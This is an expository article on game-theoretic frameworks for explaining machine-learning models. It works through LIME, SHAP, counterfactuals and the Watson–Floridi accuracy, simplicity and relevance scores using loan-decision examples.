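# The explanation game: formal frameworks for interpretable machine learning

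## Machine-learning explanations and what it means to treat them as a game

An explanation game is a formal model of the exchange between an explainer, who can examine a machine-learning model, and a recipient, who wants to understand it. The explainer sends messages about the model or answers questions, and the recipient uses these to work out how the model behaves. A score measures how well this works. Watson and Floridi set out the best-known version in *The Explanation Game* (2020), which scores explanations by their accuracy, simplicity and relevance to the person asking. Other versions draw on signalling theory, on proofs presented to a sceptical checker, and on the economics of persuasion.

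### What there is to explain

A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs, learned from past cases rather than written as rules by a programmer. A learning algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs are close to the known outcomes of those cases. The function that an explainer is meant to explain is called the target model, f.

Take a lender whose model reads an applicant's yearly income and current debt and returns a score between 0 and 100. The lender approves any application that scores 60 or more. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $13,000, scores 56 and receives a refusal. (All figures for this applicant are illustrative.)

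Explaining why the applicant scored 56 means explaining how f behaves, not whether she would have repaid the loan. f is unusually easy to study. Watson and Floridi point out that a fitted model depends only on its inputs, always gives the same output for the same inputs, and gives an output for any well-formed input, usually quickly and with little computation. An economist cannot rerun the applicant's life with a higher salary, but anyone with access to f can change the salary on her application and compute the new score.

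People call some models black boxes because they can run them without understanding them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions their owners keep secret. Credit scoring has both kinds. A traditional scorecard is a table of coefficients that a bank can hand to its regulator. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) recounts how lenders came to use models that predict better but are harder to show a regulator. A 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers found that ensembles, which pool many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters. The boosted-tree systems that followed add up hundreds of decision trees and have no such table of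 coefficients.

A local explanation deals with a single output, such as why this application scored 56. A global explanation deals with f as a whole, such as how the score varies with income and debt over every possible applicant. An explanation that is right for this applicant may be wrong for the next, just as a straight line may follow a curve closely at one point and miss it badly further along.

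An auditor may want an explanation of a model to check for discrimination, and a scientist may hope it reveals a pattern nobody knew of. Developers want explanations to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. Watson and Floridi cite an image classifier that labelled all its training photographs of farm animals correctly, then mislabelled every horse in a later test. In the training set, all the horse pictures and no others had a small watermark, and the classifier had learned to recognise the watermark instead of the horses.

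### Three explanations of one refusal

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs f on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. This formula, g, is a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that imitates f, in this case only near one input. For the refused applicant, each extra $1,000 of debt might lower the score under g by four points, and each extra $1,000 of income might raise it by half a point.

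SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, divides up the distance between this score and the average one. Suppose the average score is 70, so that there are 14 missing points to account for. Suppose also that the average is 66 over imagined applicants who share her income but have other people's debts, and 62 over those who share her debt but have other people's incomes. Income then costs 4 points if it comes into the calculation before debt and 6 if it comes after; debt costs 8 or 10. SHAP averages over the two orders:

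- income: ½ × [(66 − 70) + (56 − 62)] = −5
- debt: ½ × [(62 − 70) + (56 − 66)] = −9

A counterfactual explanation, the form that Wachter and colleagues proposed for automated decisions, gives the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. In this example, it might say that with $1,000 less debt, the applicant would have scored 60 and got the loan. Rudin discusses almost the same statement and objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to another. If g is still accurate that far from the applicant's actual figures, $8,000 more income would also have raised the score to 60. Whether that is a bigger change than paying off $1,000 of debt depends on circumstances that are not inputs to f.

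### When has an explanation succeeded?

The same refusal therefore yields two slopes, two shares and one piece of advice, and we don't yet have a way to tell which is the best explanation. Lipton (2016) and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the whole field had this problem, because researchers called their methods interpretable without defining the word or saying how to measure interpretability. In practice, many researchers judged their methods by looking at a few examples. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) still relies on Lipton's argument that different people need different properties from an explanation and that no single method applied after training provides them all.

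Measures of explanation quality have since multiplied without much agreement on which to use. In the systematic review *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications relevant to the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the target model reached its output, is the property most at risk when people judge explanations by eye. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when a heat map highlights an odd region of an image, a viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on the wrong region or the explanation method failed. Agreement with the model's outputs does not guarantee faithfulness either. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Because both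 inputs correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. The surrogate would then wrongly attribute the model's prediction for a black defendant to race.

Philosophers had long been asking what counts as an explanation. Van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that such a question always involves a contrast, stated or not. "Why was I refused?" may mean "why was I refused rather than approved?" or "why was I refused rather than my neighbour?", and a good answer to one can be useless for the other. Miller's 2019 survey of the social sciences found the same in everyday life, where people explain things to somebody in a kind of conversation and select what that person needs.

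Watson and Floridi identify an obvious gap in LIME and SHAP, which have the average output built in as their point of contrast. If the average score is 70, SHAP has no difference to explain for an applicant who scored exactly 70, yet she could sensibly ask why she had not scored 80.

If an explanation's success depends on who is asking and what they want to know, a measure of that success has to include the recipient. Game theory already provides a way to do this.

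### Players, moves, information and payoffs

A game in the mathematical sense consists of the players, the moves open to each, the information each has when moving, and the payoff each receives for every way the game can end. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in each situation that may come up. A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

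The payoffs determine what kind of game it is. When players share the same payoffs, they gain or lose together, and the only difficulty is coordination. The recipient has reason to doubt every message if one player's gain is another's loss. Many situations combine shared and opposed interests. For example, a lender may want an applicant to understand how to qualify next year but also prefer that she does not appeal this year.

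David Lewis described the simplest game of shared payoffs and messages in *Convention* (1969). In a version adapted to the loan, the refusal is caused by either too much debt or too little income, each equally likely beforehand. The explainer knows the cause and holds up a red or green card. The recipient sees only the card, then either pays down debt or looks for better-paid work. Both players score 1 if her action fits the cause and 0 otherwise.

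The explainer has four strategies: red for debt and green for income, the reverse, always red, or always green. The recipient has four ways of responding to the colours. Of the sixteen combinations, two score 1 every time, two score 0 every time, and the other twelve average ½, the same as guessing.

Two features of this small game matter for explanation. First, communication can fail even between players who want the same thing. If the explainer always shows red and the recipient ignores the card, neither can improve the score alone, so they are stuck in an equilibrium with a score of ½. Second, both perfect combinations are codes, since red can mean debt or income as long as the players agree. An outsider who sees only the perfect score cannot tell what the cards mean.

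The games in the later sections differ in these elements. In the table, a "what-if question" means a question about what the model would output if an input had a different value.

| Game | Players | Message | Payoff | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson–Floridi game | Explainer, recipient | Answers to what-if questions about a surrogate | Shared: accuracy, simplicity, relevance | Under stated conditions, explanations that cannot improve on one criterion without loss on another |
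| Prediction game | Explainer, recipient | A short extract or summary | Shared: the recipient names f's output | Nothing about f's reasons; only a measurable success rate |
| Game with an adversary | Explainer, recipient, adversary | A part of the input | Adversary gains when the recipient errs | Under added assumptions, a minimum of real information in the message |
| Prover–verifier game | Prover, weaker verifier | An answer with evidence | Prover: acceptance; verifier: correct verdicts | In idealised cases, true claims convince and false ones fail |
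| Persuasion game | Explainer with its own aims, recipient | Whatever the explainer selects | Separate, partly opposed | A rational recipient who knows the explainer's strategy loses nothing on average by listening |

### Another game under the same name

Searches for "the explanation game" also turn up work on a different kind of game, in which the players are a model's input features. The SHAP calculation above comes from this branch of game theory, which is about dividing the proceeds of joint work. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the Shapley value behind it to the 1950s. Income and debt "cooperate" to produce a score, and the theory assigns each its share, −5 and −9 in the example. These games involve no communication or understanding between players. Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019), on explaining models with Shapley values, belongs to this family. The title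 of the 2023 paper also refers to games among features, so it is not a claim about games between an explainer and a recipient, which are the only games discussed from here on.

### Why not train an interpretable model instead?

Rudin objects to using surrogates to explain black-box models at all. If a readable surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it agreed with the black box only 90% of the time, say, it would be wrong the other 10%, and the reader could not know in which cases. For high-stakes decisions, she wants developers to train a model that people can read directly. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

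The general argument behind the example starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that for many datasets, many different models predict about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough, some of them are probably simple.

Watson and Floridi reply that the set of good models for a given problem is not guaranteed to contain a readable one, citing the "no free lunch" theorem (roughly, that no learning method is best at everything). They add that firms protect their models as intellectual property, so even a readable model would be a black box to outsiders.

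Both replies are weaker than they look. The theorem covers all conceivable problems, whereas Rudin's claim is about the kind that courts and banks have. The point about secrecy is true, and Rudin agrees that COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. But Watson and Floridi's game assumes that the explainer faces no intellectual-property restrictions and can query f at will, so it does not cover the secret models that are supposed to make it necessary.

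Rudin has since narrowed her claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and offered an explanation for it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) contrasts these with problems that have settled answers, such as whether a photograph shows a chair. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which pushes developers towards simpler classes of model, in which a larger share perform about equally well. Lending is noisy, and Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac and reported in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. She accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language.

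Recent results on credit data tend to support Rudin, but tabular foundation models complicate her case. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used SHAP, a method Rudin distrusts, to pick ten features from a boosted-tree model of Lending Club loans, then trained the kind of readable models she wants on those ten and got comparable performance. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a great many tables, most of them synthetic. It takes in a lender's past cases along with the new application and predicts without further training, so the lender has no coefficients of its own to show. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets and found that the newest of these models had the best average results, with the largest gains where data were few or defaults rare.

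How far ahead such models are depends on the measure. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a running benchmark of 51 real tabular tasks that rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model does better on a given dataset. The readable model in the comparison is the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features. In the November 2026 standings printed in *TabAbax* (2026), its tuned version scores 1,254, against 1,359 for XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree system, and 1,957 for the leader. By the Elo formula, the leader should beat the tuned explainable boosting machine more than 50 times for each loss.

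However, Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. In the same standings, the best method on each dataset has on average 20.6% less error than the readable model, 17.8% less than XGBoost and 4.4% less than the leader. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well against the boosted trees she was writing about, but less well against newer methods. It may still be worth giving up a fifth less error for a model that a judge or loan officer can check line by line, particularly where the error was already small. That choice rarely exists for text and images. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy, but no known set of rules or scorecard can do what a large language model does, so people who want to know why one gave a particular answer have to ask for an explanation afterwards.

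## One round of the Watson–Floridi game, step by step

Watson and Floridi call the recipient Alice and the explainer Bob. Alice wants to know why f gave one particular output. Bob has no interests of his own and helps her until she can predict how f would respond to similar inputs.

Alice may want to audit f for discrimination, to validate that it is right for the right reasons, or to discover an unknown pattern, such as a link between gene activity and the course of a disease. Of these aims, only discovery is about more than f itself, and it assumes that a model that predicts well has probably captured something real. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) adds a fourth aim, recourse, in which Alice wants to know what she could do to get a different output.

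### Why models are easier to explain than nature

Watson and Floridi call the three properties that make f easy to study completeness, precision and forthcomingness.

A model is complete because nothing except its inputs can affect its output. Suppose f uses an applicant's postcode, which is a proxy for race, but not her race itself. Changing her race while leaving her postcode alone makes no difference to the score, even if f in effect penalises people from black neighbourhoods. To learn how race affects the score, Bob has to study a larger system in which race influences postcode and postcode influences the score. That system probably isn't complete, even though f is.

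A model is precise if it always returns the same output for the same input. Some Bayesian models predict by random sampling, so their outputs vary slightly, although the average converges as the number of samples grows. The output of a language model that samples its words at random varies much more, and Bob would have to explain both individual answers and the probabilities behind them.

When Bob can query the model f, he can get an output for any well-formed input, usually with little effort. He could in principle learn everything about f by trying every combination of input values, but 30 input variables, each tried at ten values, would take 10³⁰ queries, so he has to choose which ones to make. Trade secrecy can stop him from querying the model at all. Journalists at ProPublica could not query COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of re-arrest, and had to reconstruct its behaviour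 from defendants whose scores they knew. Later studies of the same data disagreed about how far COMPAS relied on race.

### What Alice and Bob bring

Watson and Floridi use the example of a model that reads handwritten digits and mistakes a "1" for a "7". The table shows this example next to a toy loan case with a new lender, whose model approves an application when 2 × income + savings is at least 100, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Alice, who does not know the formula, earns $30,000 and has $20,000 in savings. Her score is 80, so the model rejects her application.

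| Alice specifies | Misread digit | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction | "7" | Refusal |
| A contrast | "1" | Approval |
| A level of abstraction | Curves and edges | Income and savings, each low or high |
| Possible actions | Deploy f, or don't | Save more, or save more and also find better-paid work |
| Causal hypotheses | A horizontal line through the digit makes f answer "7", or it doesn't | Either high income or high savings is enough, or an applicant needs both |
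| Prior probabilities | Depend on her experience of such models | ½ each |
| Utilities | Include the cost of misreading digits | Approval +10, saving −3, changing jobs −4 |

Bob can tell from the contrast which facts matter. "The digit has no closed loops" may explain why f did not answer "8" or "9", but it doesn't help someone who expected a "1". The game also assumes that Alice updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

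Bob brings a family of surrogate models, such as linear formulas or short lists of if-then rules. He also brings a loss function, which measures a surrogate's mistakes, and a kernel, which gives more weight to inputs close to Alice's. Without a kernel, the explanation is global. Bob may use the kernel when he fits the surrogate or only when he measures its error.

### Steps 1 and 2: translating the problem

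In step 1, Bob creates a mapping ψ from the variables f uses to the ones Alice wants. In the digit example, f takes an image of 28 × 28 pixels and returns one of ten labels. Alice's contrast reduces these to two, "1" and "not 1". Her level of abstraction turns the 784 pixel values into features such as the presence of a horizontal line. In the loan case, incomes of $30,000 and $40,000 become "low" and "high", and savings of $20,000 and $40,000 also become "low" and "high".

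Bob also has to translate in the other direction, because f only accepts pixels. Countless images lack a horizontal line, and f may give them different outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, avoids this problem by tying the mapping to a single image. LIME divides the image into patches and either keeps each patch as it is or turns it grey. Every combination then corresponds to exactly one image, but some explanations become impossible to state. The paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a rule that no list of patches can express.

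Watson and Floridi think the mapping may be the most important step in the game, but they have no general method for it. Biologists have conventions for grouping genes into pathways, and vision researchers have conventions for grouping pixels into patches, but many fields have nothing similar.

Step 2 applies only when Alice asks about something that is not an input to f, such as race in the postcode example. Bob then needs outside data to train an auxiliary model, g′, which estimates race from postcode and the other inputs. He is now modelling society, for which data are incomplete and hard to obtain, and any errors in g′ carry over into the rest of the game.

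### Steps 3 and 4: querying f and fitting g

In step 3, Bob runs f on a set of inputs and translates the results through ψ. In step 4, he fits the surrogate g to the translated results. Suppose he makes four queries about the loan and considers two surrogates. The first, the income rule, is "approve if income is at least $40,000". The second, the combined rule, is "refuse only if income and savings are both low".

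| Income | Savings | 2 × income + savings | f | Income rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 80 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30 | 40 | 100 | Approve | **Refuse** | Approve |
| 40 | 20 | 100 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 40 | 40 | 120 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The income rule is wrong on one of the four queries and the combined rule on none, but the combined rule can be wrong on other inputs. Someone with an income of $45,000 and savings of $5,000 scores only 95, so f refuses, while both rules would approve.

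The kernel can matter as much as the queries. A savings rule, "approve if savings are at least $40,000", also makes one mistake, in the third row, so without a kernel it ties with the income rule. Bob could instead use the kernel from LIME, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from Alice's application in thousands of dollars and σ is a width he sets to 20. The four rows would then get weights of 1, 0.37, 0.78 and 0.29. The income rule's weighted error would fall to 15%, and the savings rule's would rise to 32%. The income rule does better only because the two savings figures are $20,000 apart and the two incomes are $10,000 apart. If Bob counts a step from low to high as the same distance for either variable, the rules tie again, so the choice of units can determine whether Alice hears about her income or her savings.

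### Steps 5 and 6: Alice's questions and her own model

In step 5, Alice asks what-if questions of the form E[Y′ | do(X′ = x′)], the expected output if somebody sets the variable X′ to x′. This can differ from the average output among people who already have that value. For example, high earners often have large savings too, but when Alice asks about a higher income, she changes her income in the question and keeps her savings the same.

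Bob answers from g, not f, and tells her how large g's error is. Watson and Floridi argue that consulting f itself would only give her more labels as unexplained as the one she started with. But g's answers can be wrong. If she asks the income rule what would have happened with savings of $40,000, it predicts a refusal, although f would have approved her. She learns that the rule is wrong in one case out of four, but Bob does not have to tell her which one.

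In step 6, after many such questions, Alice builds her own model, h, which predicts g's output. The error of h measures how simple g is for her, regardless of g's length or number of parameters. Suppose she learns the income rule perfectly but misunderstands the combined rule and expects it to refuse people with high income and low savings. Then h has an error of 0 for the income rule and ¼ for the combined rule, while g's errors in predicting f are ¼ and 0. The income rule is therefore simpler for her but less accurate. With either rule, Alice predicts f correctly in three cases out of four, but the case she gets wrong is different.

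### Steps 7 and 8: beliefs and actions

In step 7, Alice updates her beliefs about the causal hypotheses, using the answers she received and the errors of g and h. The income rule has an error of one in four under both hypotheses, so she keeps each at ½. If either high income or high savings is enough, the rule is wrong about people with low income and high savings. If an applicant needs both, it is wrong about people with high income and low savings.

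If applicants needed both, the combined rule would be wrong in two cases out of four. Bob reports no errors, so Alice concludes that either is enough.

In step 8, she works out the expected utility of each action. Saving more is worth 10 − 3 = 7 if either action alone is enough and −3 if she needs both. Saving more and changing jobs is worth 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 in either case. With the income rule, saving alone has an expected utility of ½ × 7 + ½ × (−3) = 2, so she does both, for an expected utility of 3. With the combined rule, she only saves more, for a utility of 7. The income rule was easier to learn, but with it she changes jobs when saving more would have been enough.

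The round ends with scores for accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Alice and Bob can then play again with another mapping or another family of surrogates.

### LIME and SHAP as shorter versions of the game

LIME covers steps 1, 3 and 4. From a family G of simple models, it picks the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L is the error of g, πₓ is the kernel and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the usual version, G contains linear formulas, L is the squared error and Ω allows at most K non-zero weights. The limit K takes the place of Alice's model h. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could depend on how much the user can handle, but they keep it constant in their paper.

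SHAP looks different because it comes from a theory of sharing out payoffs, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that it is also a surrogate fit. The surrogate is

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M,

where z′ᵢ is 1 if input i has the applicant's own value and 0 if its value is unknown. The shares φ₁ to φ_M are exactly the Shapley values if Bob uses squared error, no complexity penalty and the kernel

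π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)].

Here M is the number of inputs, k is the number known, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so g must equal the average score when no inputs are known and the applicant's actual score when all are.

For the applicant who scored 56, for example, the average score was 70 with nothing known about her, 66 with only her income known, and 62 with only her debt known. Bob therefore wants shares for income and debt as close as possible to −4 and −8, but they must add up to −14, the gap between 70 and 56. Both cases have the same weight, so he splits the remaining −2 equally and gets −5 and −9, as in the earlier calculation.

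With four inputs, this kernel assigns a weight of ¼ when one or three are known and ⅛ when two are. An imagined applicant who shares one value with Alice therefore counts as much as one who shares three, so the kernel does not measure closeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that LIME's kernel does not produce Shapley values and that different kernels give different attributions.

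SHAP as originally defined also differs from the game in how it handles what-if questions. Merrick and Taly imagine a model that recommends hiring every man and no woman as a furniture mover. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the original definition attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, although the model doesn't use lifting. Lifting gets credit because learning that someone lifts well shows that he is a man, which raises the expected output. KernelSHAP, the common approximation, instead fills in unknown inputs from the whole population, which is closer to setting a value than to observing it. It attributes 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting.

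### Can Alice choose the contrast?

Watson and Floridi object that LIME and SHAP have the average built in as their contrast. That was a fair description of the defaults, but it was already doubtful that the methods allowed no other contrast when they wrote the paper, which its online record dates to 26 December 2019.

LIME can explain any function that returns a number, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain each label of a classifier separately. In the digit example, Alice could ask for one explanation of "7" and another of "1". Bob could also apply LIME to the difference between the two probabilities to answer "why 7 rather than 1?".

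With SHAP, the contrast depends on the reference group, the people whose values replace unknown inputs. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* appeared in June 2019. That September, Merrick and Taly argued that the recipient of an explanation should choose the reference group deliberately. They tested this on a model of Lending Club loans. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for a high-income borrower, which was too high for approval. The average predicted risk was 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for those the lender would accept.

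| Input | Share, compared with all applicants | Share, compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A borrower who saw only the comparison with all applicants would conclude that debt, credit score and income had nothing to do with the refusal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also describes several ways to interpret Shapley values as contrasts.

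Watson later accepted that the definition of Shapley values allows the reference group to be changed. Shapley values can therefore answer the applicant who scored exactly the average of 70 and wants to know why she did not score 80. If the reference group consists of people who scored 80, her shares must add up to −10.

Watson's version also covers steps 7 and 8 by choosing the reference group that gives the recipient the highest expected utility. He illustrates it with a model of diabetes progression fitted to 442 patients, and with two imaginary men, Bert and Ernie, who have identical medical records. Bert refuses to give up bread and pasta, and Ernie refuses to give up meat. With a reference group chosen for Bert, body mass index gets a share of 95 and blood pressure 29, which points to a low-fat diet. With one chosen for Ernie, the shares are 43 and 67, which points to a low-carbohydrate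 diet. However, the procedure can only rank the reference groups it is given, and it doesn't specify how Bert, Ernie or their doctor should come up with them.

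## Scoring an explanation by accuracy, simplicity and relevance

Each round of the Watson–Floridi game produces three scores. The accuracy score is the error of Bob's surrogate g when it predicts the target model f. The simplicity score is the error of Alice's own model h when it predicts g. Relevance is the expected utility of Alice's best action after she updates her beliefs. Watson and Floridi multiply relevance by −1 and call the result irrelevance, so that lower is better for all three scores.

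### Why accuracy is not enough

Bob could reduce the first error to zero by giving Alice f itself. Watson and Floridi imagine an image classifier with a hundred layers of a million parameters each, which correctly recognises a cat in a photograph. Bob writes out the whole formula. It gives the right output for the photograph, and would still do so if someone replaced the cat with a dog. But Alice can't work through the formula in her head, so she would have to run the program for every what-if question.

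The simplicity score excludes this kind of explanation because Alice would predict its outputs badly. Other measures of simplicity don't depend on the recipient. The philosopher Karl Popper, for example, proposed counting a theory's free parameters. Watson and Floridi doubt that simplicity exists independently of anyone's mind, and argue that even if it did, it would be little use to Alice.

The two errors can add up. When the outputs are labels such as "approve" and "refuse", Alice can be wrong about f only where g is wrong about f or she is wrong about g. If g is wrong about f in 10% of cases and she is wrong about g in 5%, she is wrong about f in at most 15%. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) considers a similar objection, that Alice and Bob together amount to a new model, which a second Alice could ask a second Bob to explain, and so on without end.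 Watson replies that each game stops when its Alice has what she needs. He compares a long chain of games to a game of telephone, in which each player adds a few mistakes to the message.

### The box and the frontier

The players choose a limit for each score in advance. An explanation is satisfactory if

- g's error is at most ε₁,
- h's error is at most ε₂, and
- irrelevance is at most ε₃.

With the three scores as axes, these limits enclose a box, and every explanation inside it is good enough. Watson and Floridi give the scores equal weight but allow players to choose other weights.

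"The explanation game" uses Pareto dominance to compare explanations. One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the rest. The explanations that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier, and Alice can pick whichever of them suits her.

Alice, who was refused a loan in the previous section's example, has low income and low savings. The income rule approves everyone with a high income, and the combined rule refuses only people with both low income and low savings. The table adds a third surrogate, "approve everyone", which is not in Watson and Floridi's paper.

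| Surrogate | g's error | h's error | Expected utility of Alice's best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | ¼ | 0 | 3 |
| Combined rule | 0 | ¼ | 7 |
| Approve everyone | ¼ | 0 | 7 |

"Approve everyone" is wrong about one applicant in four. It would be wrong about three if applicants needed both high income and high savings, so Alice can infer from the reported error that either is enough. She then saves more, which gives her a utility of 7. "Approve everyone" dominates the income rule, even though Alice is the one applicant it gets wrong.

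The kernel from the previous section would prevent this, because it raises the error of "approve everyone" to 41%, compared with 15% for the income rule. Watson and Floridi also start from conditions set out by the philosopher James Woodward that would exclude "approve everyone". An explanation must give the actual outcome for the actual inputs, and correctly give a different outcome for some other inputs. "Approve everyone" meets neither condition, but none of the three scores measures this.

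Now suppose Alice wants both errors to be at most 10% and the expected utility to be at least 5. Without the kernel, the frontier consists of the combined rule and "approve everyone". Both lie outside the box, because the first is too hard for her and the second is too inaccurate. Alice can relax a limit, for instance by accepting an h error of 25%, which lets in the combined rule. Otherwise, she and Bob can play another round with a different mapping or different surrogates, which may produce a better frontier.

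The relevance limit is harder to set than the other two because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, while an error rate of 10% has a fixed meaning. Adding 10 to all of Alice's payoffs would make every explanation 10 points more relevant without changing any of her decisions.

### The biased bank

Watson and Floridi introduce relevance with an example about a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. Local law protects applicants from discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, who in this example is a poor black woman.

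Bob can offer two surrogates: a wealth rule that approves rich applicants and refuses poor ones, and a race rule that approves white applicants and refuses black ones.

| Applicant | Bank | Wealth rule | Race rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, white | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Rich, black | Approve | Approve | **Refuse** |
| Poor, white | Approve | **Refuse** | Approve |
| Poor, black (Alice) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

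If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, each rule is wrong in one case out of four, so the two explanations are equally accurate. They also have the same simplicity error, 0, because Alice can learn either rule perfectly.

Alice is deciding whether to sue. Suing pays −1 if wealth was the cause of the refusal and 5 if race was. Not suing pays 0 in either case. She starts by giving each cause a probability of ½. After the explanation "wealth" she gives wealth a probability of 0.9, and after "race" she gives race 0.9. The expected utility of suing is then

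- after "wealth": 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4
- after "race": 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

If the explanation is "wealth", her best action is not to sue, which is worth 0. If it is "race", her best action is to sue, which is worth 4.4. "Race" is therefore more relevant, and it dominates "wealth" because their other scores are equal.

The bank would rather cite "wealth", which is just as accurate and simple. Watson and Floridi use the term "counterfactual eclipse" for cases where an explanation that doesn't serve the recipient's interests hides one that does. They warn that if auditors looked only at accuracy and simplicity, a racist lender could escape notice as long as its black applicants also fell short in some other way. They knew of no method that guarded against this.

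### Welcome news and useful news

Watson and Floridi's comparison leaves out what Alice would have done without any explanation, but their figures are enough to work it out. At her starting beliefs, suing has an expected value of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 5 = 2, so she would have sued anyway.

| | No explanation | "Wealth" | "Race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that race was the cause | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
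| Expected utility of suing | 2 | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| Best action | Sue | Don't sue | Sue |
| Relevance as Watson and Floridi define it | | 0 | 4.4 |
| Gain from changing her action, by her new beliefs | | 0.4 | 0 |

"Race" makes Alice more confident but does not change what she does. "Wealth" leads her to drop the case, because she now expects a payoff of −0.4 from pursuing it. If the purpose of relevance is to inform her decision, "wealth" is the more relevant explanation, which is the opposite of the published ranking.

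Decision theorists usually measure the value of information by how much it improves decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to explanations. They take the expected utility of an ideal agent who sees a signal and acts on it, and subtract the most that the agent could expect without the signal. In their notation,

Δ = R − R∅.

R is an average over all the signals the agent might receive. In the bank example, Alice's average belief after hearing from Bob must equal her belief beforehand, so she must expect "wealth" and "race" with equal probability. Then R is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4.4 = 2.2. Since R∅ is 2, Bob's message is worth 0.2, all of which comes from the possibility that he says "wealth".

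The relevance score is instead higher when an explanation is good news for Alice. If suing were her only option, no explanation could help her choose, but "race" would still score 4.4 and "wealth" −0.4. A value-of-information measure would give both 0. Adding 10 to all her payoffs would not change that measure's results either, because the 10 would cancel out in the subtraction.

Guo and colleagues estimate such values from real data, using hospital records to model a doctor's decision about whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5. Using the patients' data well raised the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best expected score without the data. An explanation of a model's prediction is computed from the prediction and the same data, so an ideal doctor would learn nothing new from it.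 Guo and colleagues therefore treat 0.12 as the most that any explanation could add to a real doctor's expected score. On their own, LIME and SHAP explanations carried less of this value than examples of similar patients did.

*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) also measures a change. It defines a different explanation game, in which an explanation's effectiveness is the increase in the recipient's understanding from the start of the game to the end. Effectiveness is negative if the recipient ends up understanding less, and the recipient may overestimate it. The recipient's initial understanding gives the score a baseline, but a recipient who understands more may not make better decisions.

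### Two causes at once

Alice's probabilities for "wealth" and "race" add up to 1, as if only one could be the cause. But the bank would have approved her if she had been either rich or white.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe the common but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Alice's poverty and her race both pass. For a rich white applicant, neither wealth nor race passes as a cause of approval, because either would have been enough alone. In a similar case from the paper, a woman has a tan after visiting both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. Harding and colleagues treat both visits as causes, so they need a broader test.

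An expected-utility calculation works only if exactly one of the listed states is true, and Guo and colleagues make this a condition of their framework. The bank example can meet this condition if Alice's hypotheses become "wealth alone" and "race, at least in part". The second hypothesis is then true, but the explanation "wealth" reduces her belief in it from 0.5 to 0.1.

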